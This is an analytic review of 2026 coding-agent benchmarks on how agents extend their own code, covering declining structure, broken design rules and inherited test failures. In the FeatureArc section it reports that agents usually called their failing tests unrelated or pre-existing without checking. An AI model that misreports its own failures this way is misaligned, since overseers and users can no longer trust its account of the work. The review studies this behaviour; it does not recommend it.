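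SWE-STEP (April 2026, when its name was SWE-STEPS) compares isolated and sequential work on the same pull requests. It has 168 tasks, which together contain 963 pull requests from six Python projects. Shastry and colleagues used three settings. In the isolated setting, every pull request starts from the developers' code. In the sequential one, the agent keeps its own code and the conversation. In the third, the agent receives all the requirements at once and has to write a plan before it edits anything. These are the shares of pull requests that agents completed on a subset of 15 tasks with 80 pull requests:

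| Model | Isolated | Sequential | All requirements at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 56.3% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.8% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.3% | 31.3% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 43.8% | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Shastry and colleagues conclude that isolated tests overestimate performance by up to 20 percentage points. In the table, the gap between isolated and sequential work ranges from 7.5 to 22.5 points. On a larger subset of 276 pull requests, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 56.5% in isolated work to 36.6% in sequential work.

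The last column is relevant to foresight because the agents received all the requirements at once and could prepare for later ones. Three of the five models did worse than when the requirements arrived one by one, and Claude's advantage was a single pull request. The agents may not have known how to use the information, but having to handle several pull requests' worth of work at once could also have cancelled any benefit.

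Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, while FeatureArc (October 2026) tested models from the second half of that year. Its 73 tasks have 263 stages in total, and each task follows one feature of a real project through successive extensions. The agent gets the specification for one stage at a time and is never told whether it passed. At the end, a separate set of tests checks the whole feature on the final code.

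| Model | First stage | Later stages, if all earlier ones passed | Whole feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 79.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 76.1% | 37.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 60.3% | 75.0% | 34.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 66.2% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.1% | 61.5% | 17.8% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 70.1% | 28.5% |

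Agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more stages. Late-2026 models also score low on SlopCodeBench, where Snorkel AI lists a strict solve rate of 16% for GPT-6 Astra.

The fall from first stage to whole feature and the fall in SWE-STEP measure different things. A whole feature is more work than its first stage, so agents would complete fewer whole features than first stages even if building on their own code did no harm. Wang and colleagues didn't run the later stages from the developers' code, so their results don't show how much of the fall comes from agents building on their own code.

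### Confusion from the conversation

Some of the fall in SWE-STEP occurs because the agent works on the wrong request, regardless of the quality of its code. Shastry and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro classify 45 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the sequential setting. In 20 of them (44.4%), the agent was working on an earlier request. In one case, its task was to fix a crash in `json_normalize`, a function in the data library pandas. It saw test results left over from a pull request about a different function, mistook them for the current requirement and rewrote that function, leaving the crash unfixed.

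An agent could make this mistake on a perfectly designed codebase. Shastry and colleagues also tried clearing the conversation after each pull request, using a different coding tool, Aider. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 21% of the fail-to-pass tests with the full conversation and 38% with a cleared one, about the same as on isolated tasks. These averages would suggest that the conversation caused nearly all of the loss, but they may be unreliable. The project-by-project figures printed for this setting are identical to those for another, so at least one set is wrong.

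Long conversations seem to harm newer models less. In FeatureArc, agents whose scaffold had compressed the earlier conversation passed the tests for new behaviour about 5 or 6 percentage points less often than agents with a similar number of tool calls and no compression. A conversation can also save work. Partway through the sequences in SWE-Milestone, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than on the same milestones in isolation, probably because they already knew the project. Their effort rose again later, when they had more errors to deal with.

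### Measures of code quality

Test results show only indirectly whether code is hard to extend, so two of the groups also measured the code itself. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' successful solutions with the developers' versions. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as line length and naming. But all 20 did worse on a maintainability index, which takes account of the code's complexity, measured by how many paths run through it.

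The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues interpret the developers' extra lines as an investment in structure. That may be right, but the programmer agent had instructions to make only necessary changes. Reorganising the billing library to make yen easy to add later would have violated those instructions.

For SWE-STEP, Shastry and colleagues used SonarQube, a code analysis tool, to track two measures of what they call repository health. Cognitive complexity estimates how hard the code is to follow, and the SQALE index estimates the work needed to fix the maintenance problems the tool detects. In Haystack, a library for building AI applications, Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven pull requests, but its SQALE index rose sharply near the end while the developers' stayed close to zero. In Moto, a tool for testing cloud software, the same model's code grew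 steadily more complex, while the developers sometimes made theirs simpler.

The conference abstract of *Beyond Isolated Tasks* states that agents "steadily degrade repository health". The evidence for "steadily" is weak. It comes from the subset of the 15 tasks that had more than five pull requests. In three of the six projects, the agents' curves were flat or erratic, partly because the agents often failed to write the necessary code. These agents, too, had instructions to keep their changes minimal.

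### Foresight or accumulated errors

A low score on a chain doesn't require poor design, or even any decline in the agent's ability. The ten agents in FeatureArc passed 62.7% of first stages, and 70.1% of later stages when everything before had passed. For a feature with three stages, those rates give

0.627 × 0.701 × 0.701 = 0.31

The agents completed 28.5% of the features, which had 3.6 stages on average. Ordinary failures at a constant rate would produce roughly this result.

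If agents' correct code were becoming harder to build on, pass rates should fall at later stages even in runs with no earlier failures. Wang and colleagues found no downward trend in such runs, where the pass rate stayed between 67% and 78% from the second stage on. The runs that reach later stages without a failure may involve easier features and stronger agents, which could hide a decline. Most of the features also involve only a few changes, and design problems may appear only after more.

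Earlier mistakes had a much larger effect. Agents passed the next stage's tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Hard features could explain some of this gap, since agents tend to fail several stages of them. But when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, but the gap also appeared for each agent separately.

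In 72.9% of failed later stages, a defect from an earlier stage caused at least part of the failure. In one task, for example, the first stage adds a function that starts a job, and the second adds a function that calls the first and waits for the job to finish. If the first function is broken, the second fails too, however well the agent writes it.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, agents never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Of the stages after a failure in which the agent's own tests passed at the end, only 24.5% also passed the hidden tests for new behaviour. When an agent's last test failed, the agent called the failure unrelated or older than its own work in 321 of 367 cases, but checked that claim against the starting code in only 23.

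Telling agents about their failures doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported failures to the agents and asked for corrections. The best of 12 models completed 72.1% of the tasks, but across all models, agents fixed only 15.4% of failed stages within two attempts. The errors that FeatureArc's agents noticed unprompted were probably among the easier ones to fix.

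FeatureArc and SWE-Milestone disagree about regressions. In SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues blame them for most of the decline. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found that only 3.3% of the runs in which the whole feature worked had broken something that worked before, and only 11.1% of all runs had. The difference could come from SWE-Milestone's longer chains, its older models, or its score, which drops sharply when a few dozen of several thousand tests fail.

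None of the benchmarks gives agents a fair chance to show foresight across tasks. SWE-CI reveals the end goal at the start, and the others mostly hide later requests. When project documents revealed later implementations, Wang and colleagues restored the documents to their state before the feature existed, to keep agents from copying the answer. That was sensible for their purpose, but an agent can't reasonably prepare for a launch in Japan if nothing in the project mentions one.

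Each chain also has the same agent write the code and then extend it, so a high score at later stages may reflect good preparation for later changes or just general programming skill. Researchers could separate these two explanations by taking stages that several agents had passed, then giving each agent's code to one common agent with the same next request. If that agent did better with some versions than with others, the difference would have to come from the starting code.

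## How code structure declines when agents extend their own work

Most of the chained benchmarks test an agent's own designs poorly, because their projects start from code that people wrote. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start from an empty folder, choose their own design and then extend it several times. In about three quarters of runs, the code became more repetitive, and more of its complexity ended up in functions that were already complex. It is less certain that agents do this much faster than people, or that these changes make code hard to extend.

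### Living with an early choice

The May 2026 version of SlopCodeBench has 36 handwritten problems. Each has three to eight successive stages, called checkpoints, for a total of 196. The specification at each checkpoint describes only outward behaviour, such as the commands a user can type and their expected output. The agent never sees the tests or their results. At each checkpoint after the first, it receives the new specification and the files from its previous work, but not the earlier conversation. It therefore can't mistake an old request for the current one, as agents did in SWE-STEP, but it has to work out its own design again by reading the code.

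One problem asks for a tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for a regular expression, which is a pattern of characters.
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Match code by its structure. For example, the pattern `$X == $X` should find any comparison of an expression with itself.
4. Select code by its grammatical role, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

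If the agent writes Python-specific code throughout the program at the first checkpoint, it has to find and change all those places at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If it instead gives each language its own component, which the rest of the program calls in the same way, the last request mostly means writing three more components. Any program built entirely around regular expressions needs a lot of rework at the third checkpoint, because it has to start parsing the code.

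The agent isn't told what later specifications will require, but an experienced programmer would suspect from the first one that more languages will follow. Each search rule has an optional list of languages, even though "python" is the only value allowed, and every result must state its language. The first specification gives no equally clear hint that structural matching will follow.

### Structural erosion and verbosity

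Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline after each checkpoint. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every `if` or loop. Each function f has a "complexity mass" that also depends on its number of lines of code (SLOC):

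mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has three functions. One has 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. The other two each have 25 lines and a complexity of 5, so each has a mass of 25. Only the large function is above the threshold, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8.

The measure is meant to detect agents that keep adding new features as branches in an existing function. Claude Opus 4.7 did this in a command-line tool called forge. The tool's `main` function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 at the first checkpoint to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 at the eighth, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. By then, the agent had also replaced Python's standard tool for reading command options with its own loop, which repeated nearly the same pair of branches for each of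 seven options.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

Verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that are flagged or duplicated. A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as needless checks for an empty list. If a 100-line program has 30 flagged lines and 20 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 40/100 = 0.4.

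### Scores for older and newer models

SlopCodeBench reports three solve rates. The strict rate counts a checkpoint as solved only if the code passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests. The core rate uses only tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows in an example.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, and none solved a single problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, at 14.8%. Snorkel AI's leaderboard has since added newer models, the last five rows here:

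| Model (reasoning effort) | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (medium) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (extra high) | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
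| GPT-6 Astra (medium) | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra (extra high) | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The strict rates are low partly because one unrepaired mistake makes every later checkpoint fail too. The core rates show that agents usually got the main behaviour right.

Newer models have improved more in verbosity than in solving checkpoints. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had lower erosion at higher reasoning effort. However, the leaderboard doesn't list the prompt used for each run, and the prompt can change verbosity and erosion scores considerably. The leaderboard also gives only averages over all checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse as it grows.

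In the original study, code structure usually declined as the 15 models extended their own work. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Verbosity rose almost entirely because of duplicated code, whose density grew by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns grew by only 0.3%. Prompts that asked for cleaner code lowered initial erosion and verbosity but mostly didn't stop them from rising.

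The core solve rate also fell, from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. As with FeatureArc, it's unclear how much of the fall comes from the agents' own code, because Orlanski and colleagues didn't have agents attempt the later checkpoints starting from well-designed code.

### Whether people's code declines more slowly

Human code declines too, as Lehman's law of increasing complexity predicts. To compare the two, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same scores for 473 public Python repositories, taking up to 30 commits from each one's history:

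| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

Agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose, and the two scores grew 5.0 and 6.6 times as fast.

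The figures for how fast structure declines are the least reliable. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a human repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which might be a day's work or a year's. The ratio of the two rates is therefore a poor guide to how much damage each does for the same amount of new functionality.

The difference in levels is more meaningful, but the programs are not alike. The agents' programs were new and small, while the repositories were maintained projects, some with millions of lines. Erosion is a share, so it depends on the rest of the program. If the three-function program above gained 20 more small functions, each with a mass of 25, erosion would fall from 0.8 to 200/750, or 0.27, although the large function would be no easier to work on. Small human projects might therefore also score high.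 Repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars averaged 0.33, slightly below the 0.37 for those with at least 10,000, which is some evidence against this, but stars measure popularity, which is only loosely related to size.

The verbosity score is also biased against agents, because Orlanski and colleagues based its patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. A list based on people's bad habits might have produced a smaller gap between agent and human code. The standard prompt also instructed agents to satisfy the specification and included the line "That is all you need to do", whereas the maintainers of a public project expect to work with their code for years.

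Some recent commits in the human repositories were probably written with AI help, which could make the human scores look worse, but this made little difference. Among 321 repositories with enough commits from both before and after January 2024, typical erosion rose by 0.014 and typical verbosity by 0.002.

A fairer comparison would have programmers work through the same 36 problems with the same instructions and no knowledge of what comes next. Until someone does that, the rise within the agents' runs is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on a human baseline. Some of that rise may still occur in any new program as it gains features.

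### What the two scores miss

A rise in erosion or verbosity matters mainly if it makes the next change harder, and neither score measures that directly. Splitting a function with a complexity of 20 into three with complexities of 7 or 8 would reduce its contribution to erosion to zero, even if the pieces were so entangled that a programmer still had to read all three. Duplication can be reasonable. The Hugging Face library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Developers have to repeat any change that affects all of them, but they can change one without disturbing the rest.

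Some of the most important design choices barely affect the erosion or verbosity scores. In the billing library, for example, the two return types could produce almost identical scores. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint.

In *If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026), a developer at the software company Earendil says that asking another model to grade the code is probably the most common method in the industry, but that it rarely works because judging sloppy code often takes human intuition and taste. A more promising approach is to look for a particular design mistake in a program where the better choice is known.

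### Testing for particular design mistakes

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 21 small, purpose-built C++ projects, each testing one of nine aspects of maintainability, such as reusing existing code or keeping modules independent. The agent gets an ordinary-sounding request that doesn't mention design. Its solution must pass both hidden tests of behaviour and a hidden structural check for the expected mistake.

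In one case, a function called `add` has to support integers, then two kinds of decimal number, then very large integers, over three steps. An agent can write a separate copy of the function for each type, or a single template from which the C++ compiler generates the version needed for each type. Both pass the tests, but the structural check rejects the copies because every new type would require another one. Of the 23 configurations tested, 17 wrote copies.

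This case gives agents a fairer chance to show foresight than most chained tasks. A file that calls `add` uses all four types from the beginning, so the later requests are visible in the project before the agent's first edit. Most configurations still chose the design that had to grow with each request. Each copy is one line long, so the practical harm is small here, and some programmers might prefer the copies because they are easy to read.

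Duplicating validation rules has more serious consequences. For example, a program may already have code that reads and validates search filters when an agent is asked to accept filters typed as short text, such as `status=open, priority=3`. The better solution converts the text into the program's existing format and passes it to the existing validation code. The shortcut is to validate the text separately, but then anyone who later changes which priorities are valid has to find and update two sets of rules.

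No configuration passed that case. In *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu*, Dobler (2026) reports a similar problem in newer benchmarks, where agents wrote better code than before but rebuilt existing library functions in 73–100% of solutions.

The configurations passed 36.2% of cases on average. The best, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 running as agents, passed 57.1%. Results varied greatly by type of problem. Only 2 of 46 attempts (4.3%) succeeded on the cases about avoiding unnecessary dependencies between modules, while 58.7% succeeded on those about keeping changeable data under clear control.

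Most failures came from code that didn't compile or failed its tests, not from hidden design flaws. But 64 of the 483 attempts passed the tests and failed only the structural check. These were 27% of the attempts that passed the tests.

Configurations passed 53.5% of the cases with a single change and 20.6% of those with several. This is only weak evidence that early choices cause trouble later, because the two groups contain different problems and each extra step is another chance to make an ordinary mistake. The agents couldn't run their code to catch errors, as in SWE-CI.

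The structural checks also have limits. For the filter case, the check searches the code for signs of a second validator, such as a standard function that turns text into a number, so a sound but unusual solution could fail it. Zhu and colleagues tried each check on good solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses, but every case still reflects its author's view of the right design.

### Rules from code review

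Real projects have design rules that outsiders can't easily guess. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents follow them in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*

Yu and colleagues' main example is a Django bug that produced duplicate database results. Developers first accepted a fix that called `distinct()`, since it passed all the tests. They later reverted it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and the bug stayed open for nearly ten years. Reviewers compared three options before a different fix closed it. When Yu and colleagues gave the bug to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used `distinct()` and passed the benchmark's tests.

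The researchers had a language model extract design rules from code review discussions and match them to issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. After people checked the matches, 1,787 rules remained for 495 issues in six projects. Three models then voted on whether each agent's change followed each rule, broke it or didn't involve it. Human experts agreed with the vote in 80.8% of sampled cases.

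| Agent and model | Benchmark | Passed the tests | Followed all relevant rules | Broke at least one | No rule was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |

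Yu and colleagues emphasise that agents fully satisfy the design rules in fewer than half of the issues they resolve. The share of changes that broke a rule, between 36% and 43% in the table, is the better measure, because many changes had no relevant rule to satisfy or break. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules, so a higher resolve rate gives little reason to expect better design.

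These were single edits, but violations could build up over a series. If each edit had an independent 37% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in five edits would be about 90%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, and later edits might fix some earlier violations.

The study has no human baseline, and the way it collected its rules suggests that people would have broken many of them too. Some rules come from the review of the same change that fixed the issue, where a reviewer typically commented because the developer's first version had done something else. The study therefore compares the agent, which got no review and had no access to that discussion, with what a developer produced after correction. Even some of the accepted fixes didn't follow all the rules.

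Missing information is only part of the explanation. When the researchers gave agents the relevant rules and asked them to revise their work, the share of changes that broke a rule fell only from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the models also passed fewer tests after revising. Agents in the experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues followed written conventions every time, but those were explicit standards. Rules from code review often depend on circumstances, so an agent has to judge when each one applies.

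Newer models still write working code that reviewers would not want. Senior SWE-Bench has a basic solve rate and a "tasteful" solve rate, which also accounts for design preferences and a judge's score for taste. In *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, Ehrenberg (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate of four leading models (56.8%) but the lowest tasteful rate (15.9%). Claude Fable 5 had the highest tasteful rate (29.1%) and a basic rate of 46.5%.

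## Why agents fail more often on code written by agents

SlopCodeBench and most other chained benchmarks can't show how much an agent's earlier code hinders its later work, because the later tasks may be harder. Two studies from 2026 avoided this problem by giving agents the same task twice, once in the developers' own code and once in code an agent had changed. In both studies, agents solved about 5 percentage points fewer tasks on the agent's code. Their explanations differ. One attributes part of the drop to small differences in behaviour that tests miss, and the other attributes it to tests that were already failing when the task began.

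### Code debt, drift and inherited failures

Suppose one agent has worked on the billing library and a second agent gets the next request. The second agent might fail because of code debt. For example, it may be asked to add yen when the existing `price` function returns only a number, with no currency. If code debt is the main problem, agents should do worse on agent-written code even when that code passes every test and behaves exactly like the developers' version. They should also need more work to succeed, and have the most trouble where the code is long or tangled.

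Behavioural drift is a small difference in what code does that existing tests don't catch. For example, the developers' `price` function might raise an error for a product that doesn't exist, while the agent's version returns zero. If no test covers missing products, nobody notices. The next agent, asked to add a "product not found" message, then writes code to catch an error that `price` never raises. If drift is the main problem, agents should fail even on code that passes the existing tests, and the tests they fail should involve the behaviour that changed. Measures of complexity shouldn't predict when they fail.

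An inherited test failure is a test of earlier work that already fails when a later task starts. For example, the checkout might still charge €5.11 for the notebook when the next request arrives. If inherited failures are the main reason agents fail more often on code written by agents, the disadvantage should appear only where earlier tests fail.

Whether a problem counts as drift or as an inherited test failure depends on the test suite. If somebody had written a test for a missing product, the zero would count as a test failure.

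### CodeThread: the same issue on two versions of the code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe CodeThread, a method that turns an ordinary benchmark task into a chain of two steps:

1. CodeThread takes the project as it stood before the developers fixed an issue. It empties the functions involved, keeping only their names and inputs.
2. A language model writes a description of the missing code, and an agent fills the functions in again.
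3. CodeThread keeps the result only if it passes all the pass-to-pass tests and still fails all the fail-to-pass tests. As far as the tests can tell, the agent has restored the old behaviour without fixing the issue.
4. The same model then tries to fix the issue twice, once on the agent's version and once on the developers' original.

The researchers used the SWE-agent scaffold and tasks from four benchmarks. The table shows how the resolve rate changed, in percentage points, when a model worked on its own version instead of the developers'. It covers the 406 tasks for which all four models got through the first step.

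| Tasks | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| Bug fixes | 210 | −7.6 | +0.5 | −3.8 | −5.2 |
| New features | 104 | −2.9 | −2.9 | −15.4 | −3.8 |
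| Refactoring | 70 | −7.1 | +2.9 | −15.7 | −12.9 |
| Features and refactoring | 22 | −4.5 | 0.0 | −18.2 | −4.5 |

The first four rows and the last four divide the same tasks differently. The losses were largest on refactoring, at 8.2 points on average, and smallest on bug fixes, at 4.0.

Some results are very uncertain. Claude's gain on FeatBench is one task out of 16, and GPT-5's loss there is two. The losses on SWE-bench Pro are more reliable because it has far more tasks. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, which appears to be the conference version of the study, says that agent-written code "consistently" does worse. That is too strong, because the agent's version did at least as well in four of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

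Each model also attempted some tasks that the others didn't. With those tasks included, the loss is about 5 points overall, but about 9 for GLM and only 1 for GPT-5. Any explanation of why agents fail more often on agent-written code therefore has to account for the small effect on GPT-5.

### Changed error handling

Patel and colleagues then examined the 454 cases in which a model solved the issue on one version and failed on the other. The model succeeded on the developers' version in 64.3% of these cases and on the agent's version in 35.7%. A model can succeed or fail by luck on a single run, so many of the disagreements in both directions are probably noise.

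To find out what distinguished the two groups, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 405 cases with complete data. It estimates how each feature changes the odds that only the developers' version led to success:

| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's first step changed input checks or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
| Second step added more code on the agent's version | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
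| Other models usually solved the issue | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |
| Agent's first step had more paths through the code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's first step was more deeply nested | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Agent's first step was longer | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |

An odds ratio of 1 means a feature makes no difference. If the odds would otherwise be 3 to 2 (a 60% chance), changes to input checks or error handling would raise them to about 5.5 to 2 (73%).

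None of the standard measures of the first step's complexity or size was predictive. This fits SlopCodeBench's finding that erosion barely correlated with success at the next checkpoint. The amount of code in the second step was predictive, but this is hard to interpret. An agent might write more because the existing code is hard to build on, which would be code debt, or because it has misunderstood the issue.

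Together, the features explain little. The regression's McFadden R-squared was 0.069, on a scale where 0 means the features are useless and 1 means they predict every case.

Some individual cases are clear, though. In one C program, the developers' function returned zero when a call failed. The agent's version searched the error message for certain keywords and, if it found them, printed the error and continued. The agent left this unchanged when it worked on the later issue, and that issue's test failed. In a web interface, an agent gave a menu option a `disabled` property that the original didn't have. Clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box, and all nine of the later tests failed.

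A language model judged how often drift like this caused a failure. It reviewed 262 cases in which only the developers' version led to success and the agent's first step differed from the original in more than style. The difference remained after the second step in 86% of these cases, but the model attributed the failing test to it in only 54 (20.6%). In most of the others, the model judged the failure unrelated to the difference.

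Drift is therefore the best-documented cause in CodeThread, but it accounts for about a fifth of these failures. Some of the drift may also come from the descriptions of the missing code. In the example Patel and colleagues print, a function in the astronomy library Astropy should, according to the description, raise an error if two inputs have incompatible shapes, but the steps listed in the description don't include such a check. If the original function has no check either, an agent that follows the description will drift.

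### SWE-Maintain: three tasks in a row

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark of 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each episode consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order, each with its own instruction and hidden tests.

An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once starting from its own. Each task begins in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. At every step, the developers' changes pass all the tests up to that point, except a few that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails when the agent builds on its own code, the cause must be something the agent did or failed to do.

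The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave 1,996 pairs of runs on later tasks. On the first task, both runs start from identical code, so the 1.8-point difference in favour of the agent's own run is due to chance.

On later tasks, all ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code, and the average loss was 5.6 points. The loss was 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. When success also required every earlier test to pass, the average loss rose to 14.0 points. The researchers then divided the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed the earlier tests:

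| Agent's starting code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from agent's code | Difference (95% interval) | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) | −7.6 |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) | −1.4 |
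| Passes earlier tests, new task not yet solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) | −1.1 |

Two thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test, mostly because the agents had often failed the earlier tasks. They solved only about 43% of first tasks, so more than half of the second tasks started from code with a failing test.

The 14.0 points are partly a result of the scoring. An agent that starts from broken code can succeed only if it also repairs an error that nobody has mentioned and that a hidden test would reveal. The figure describes the state in which agents leave a project, but the loss on the new task alone better measures how much the earlier code gets in the way. That loss was 7.6 points where earlier tests failed.

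Pan and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often when building on agents' code mainly because they inherit test failures, not because of code debt. Token use supports this. When agents succeeded on both versions of the code, they used about 3% more tokens on their own version, with an interval from 3% fewer to 8% more.

### Two cases from SWE-Maintain

In python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes, Claude Code had to add a function that accepts such a list as a string. The developers had wrapped the string so that the library could read it like a file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the characters that end each line, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make another part of the library accept strings. The same agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied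 the line splitting and failed for the same reason.

The parse_crontab case began with a request to make a scheduling library work in Python 3, which no longer has a function called `xrange`. The developers defined `xrange` once for the whole file, so every use of it would work. Claude Code replaced it only in code that the task's tests ran. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one.

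Later commits from the project's history added code that used `xrange`. The third task was to let a range of weekdays end in "-sun". The agent solved it on the developers' version, but 8 of the 10 tests failed on its own version because `xrange` didn't exist, an error unrelated to weekdays.

Pan and colleagues present this case as an example of the pattern in their main result, but no earlier test was failing when the third task began. It looks more like code debt, because the agent's version worked but left more work for whoever made the next change. The case is also somewhat artificial. The people who wrote the later code knew that their version of the file defined `xrange`, and in a real project somebody adding code to the agent's version would probably have noticed that it was missing.

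An agent's earlier changes sometimes helped. Among the 619 pairs in the last row of the table, the agent passed all the tests only on its own code in 53 and only on the developers' code in 36. It was more likely to succeed only on its own code when the earlier change had touched functions that the next task needed. A one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap was associated with 2.2 times the odds of that outcome, and with 14% fewer tokens when both runs succeeded.

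This doesn't show that the agents looked ahead. The researchers measured the overlap using the developers' next change, which the agent had never seen, and an agent can work in the right place by luck. The analysis was also exploratory and relied on few cases. None of the six properties they measured, which included the size and complexity of the earlier change, predicted when an agent's own code would hurt its performance. But simpler code went with more successes on the agent's code alone, which hints that structure matters.

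### Why the two studies disagree

In CodeThread, agents did worse on the agent-written version of the code, even though every first step passes the existing tests. In SWE-Maintain, however, the disadvantage disappeared once earlier tests passed.

The conflict between SWE-Maintain and CodeThread depends partly on what is counted. The 2.7-point advantage in SWE-Maintain comes from agents breaking fewer earlier tests when they worked on their own code. On the new task alone, they did 1.1 points worse with their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. This is compatible with GPT-5's small loss in CodeThread, but not with the overall loss of about 5 points.

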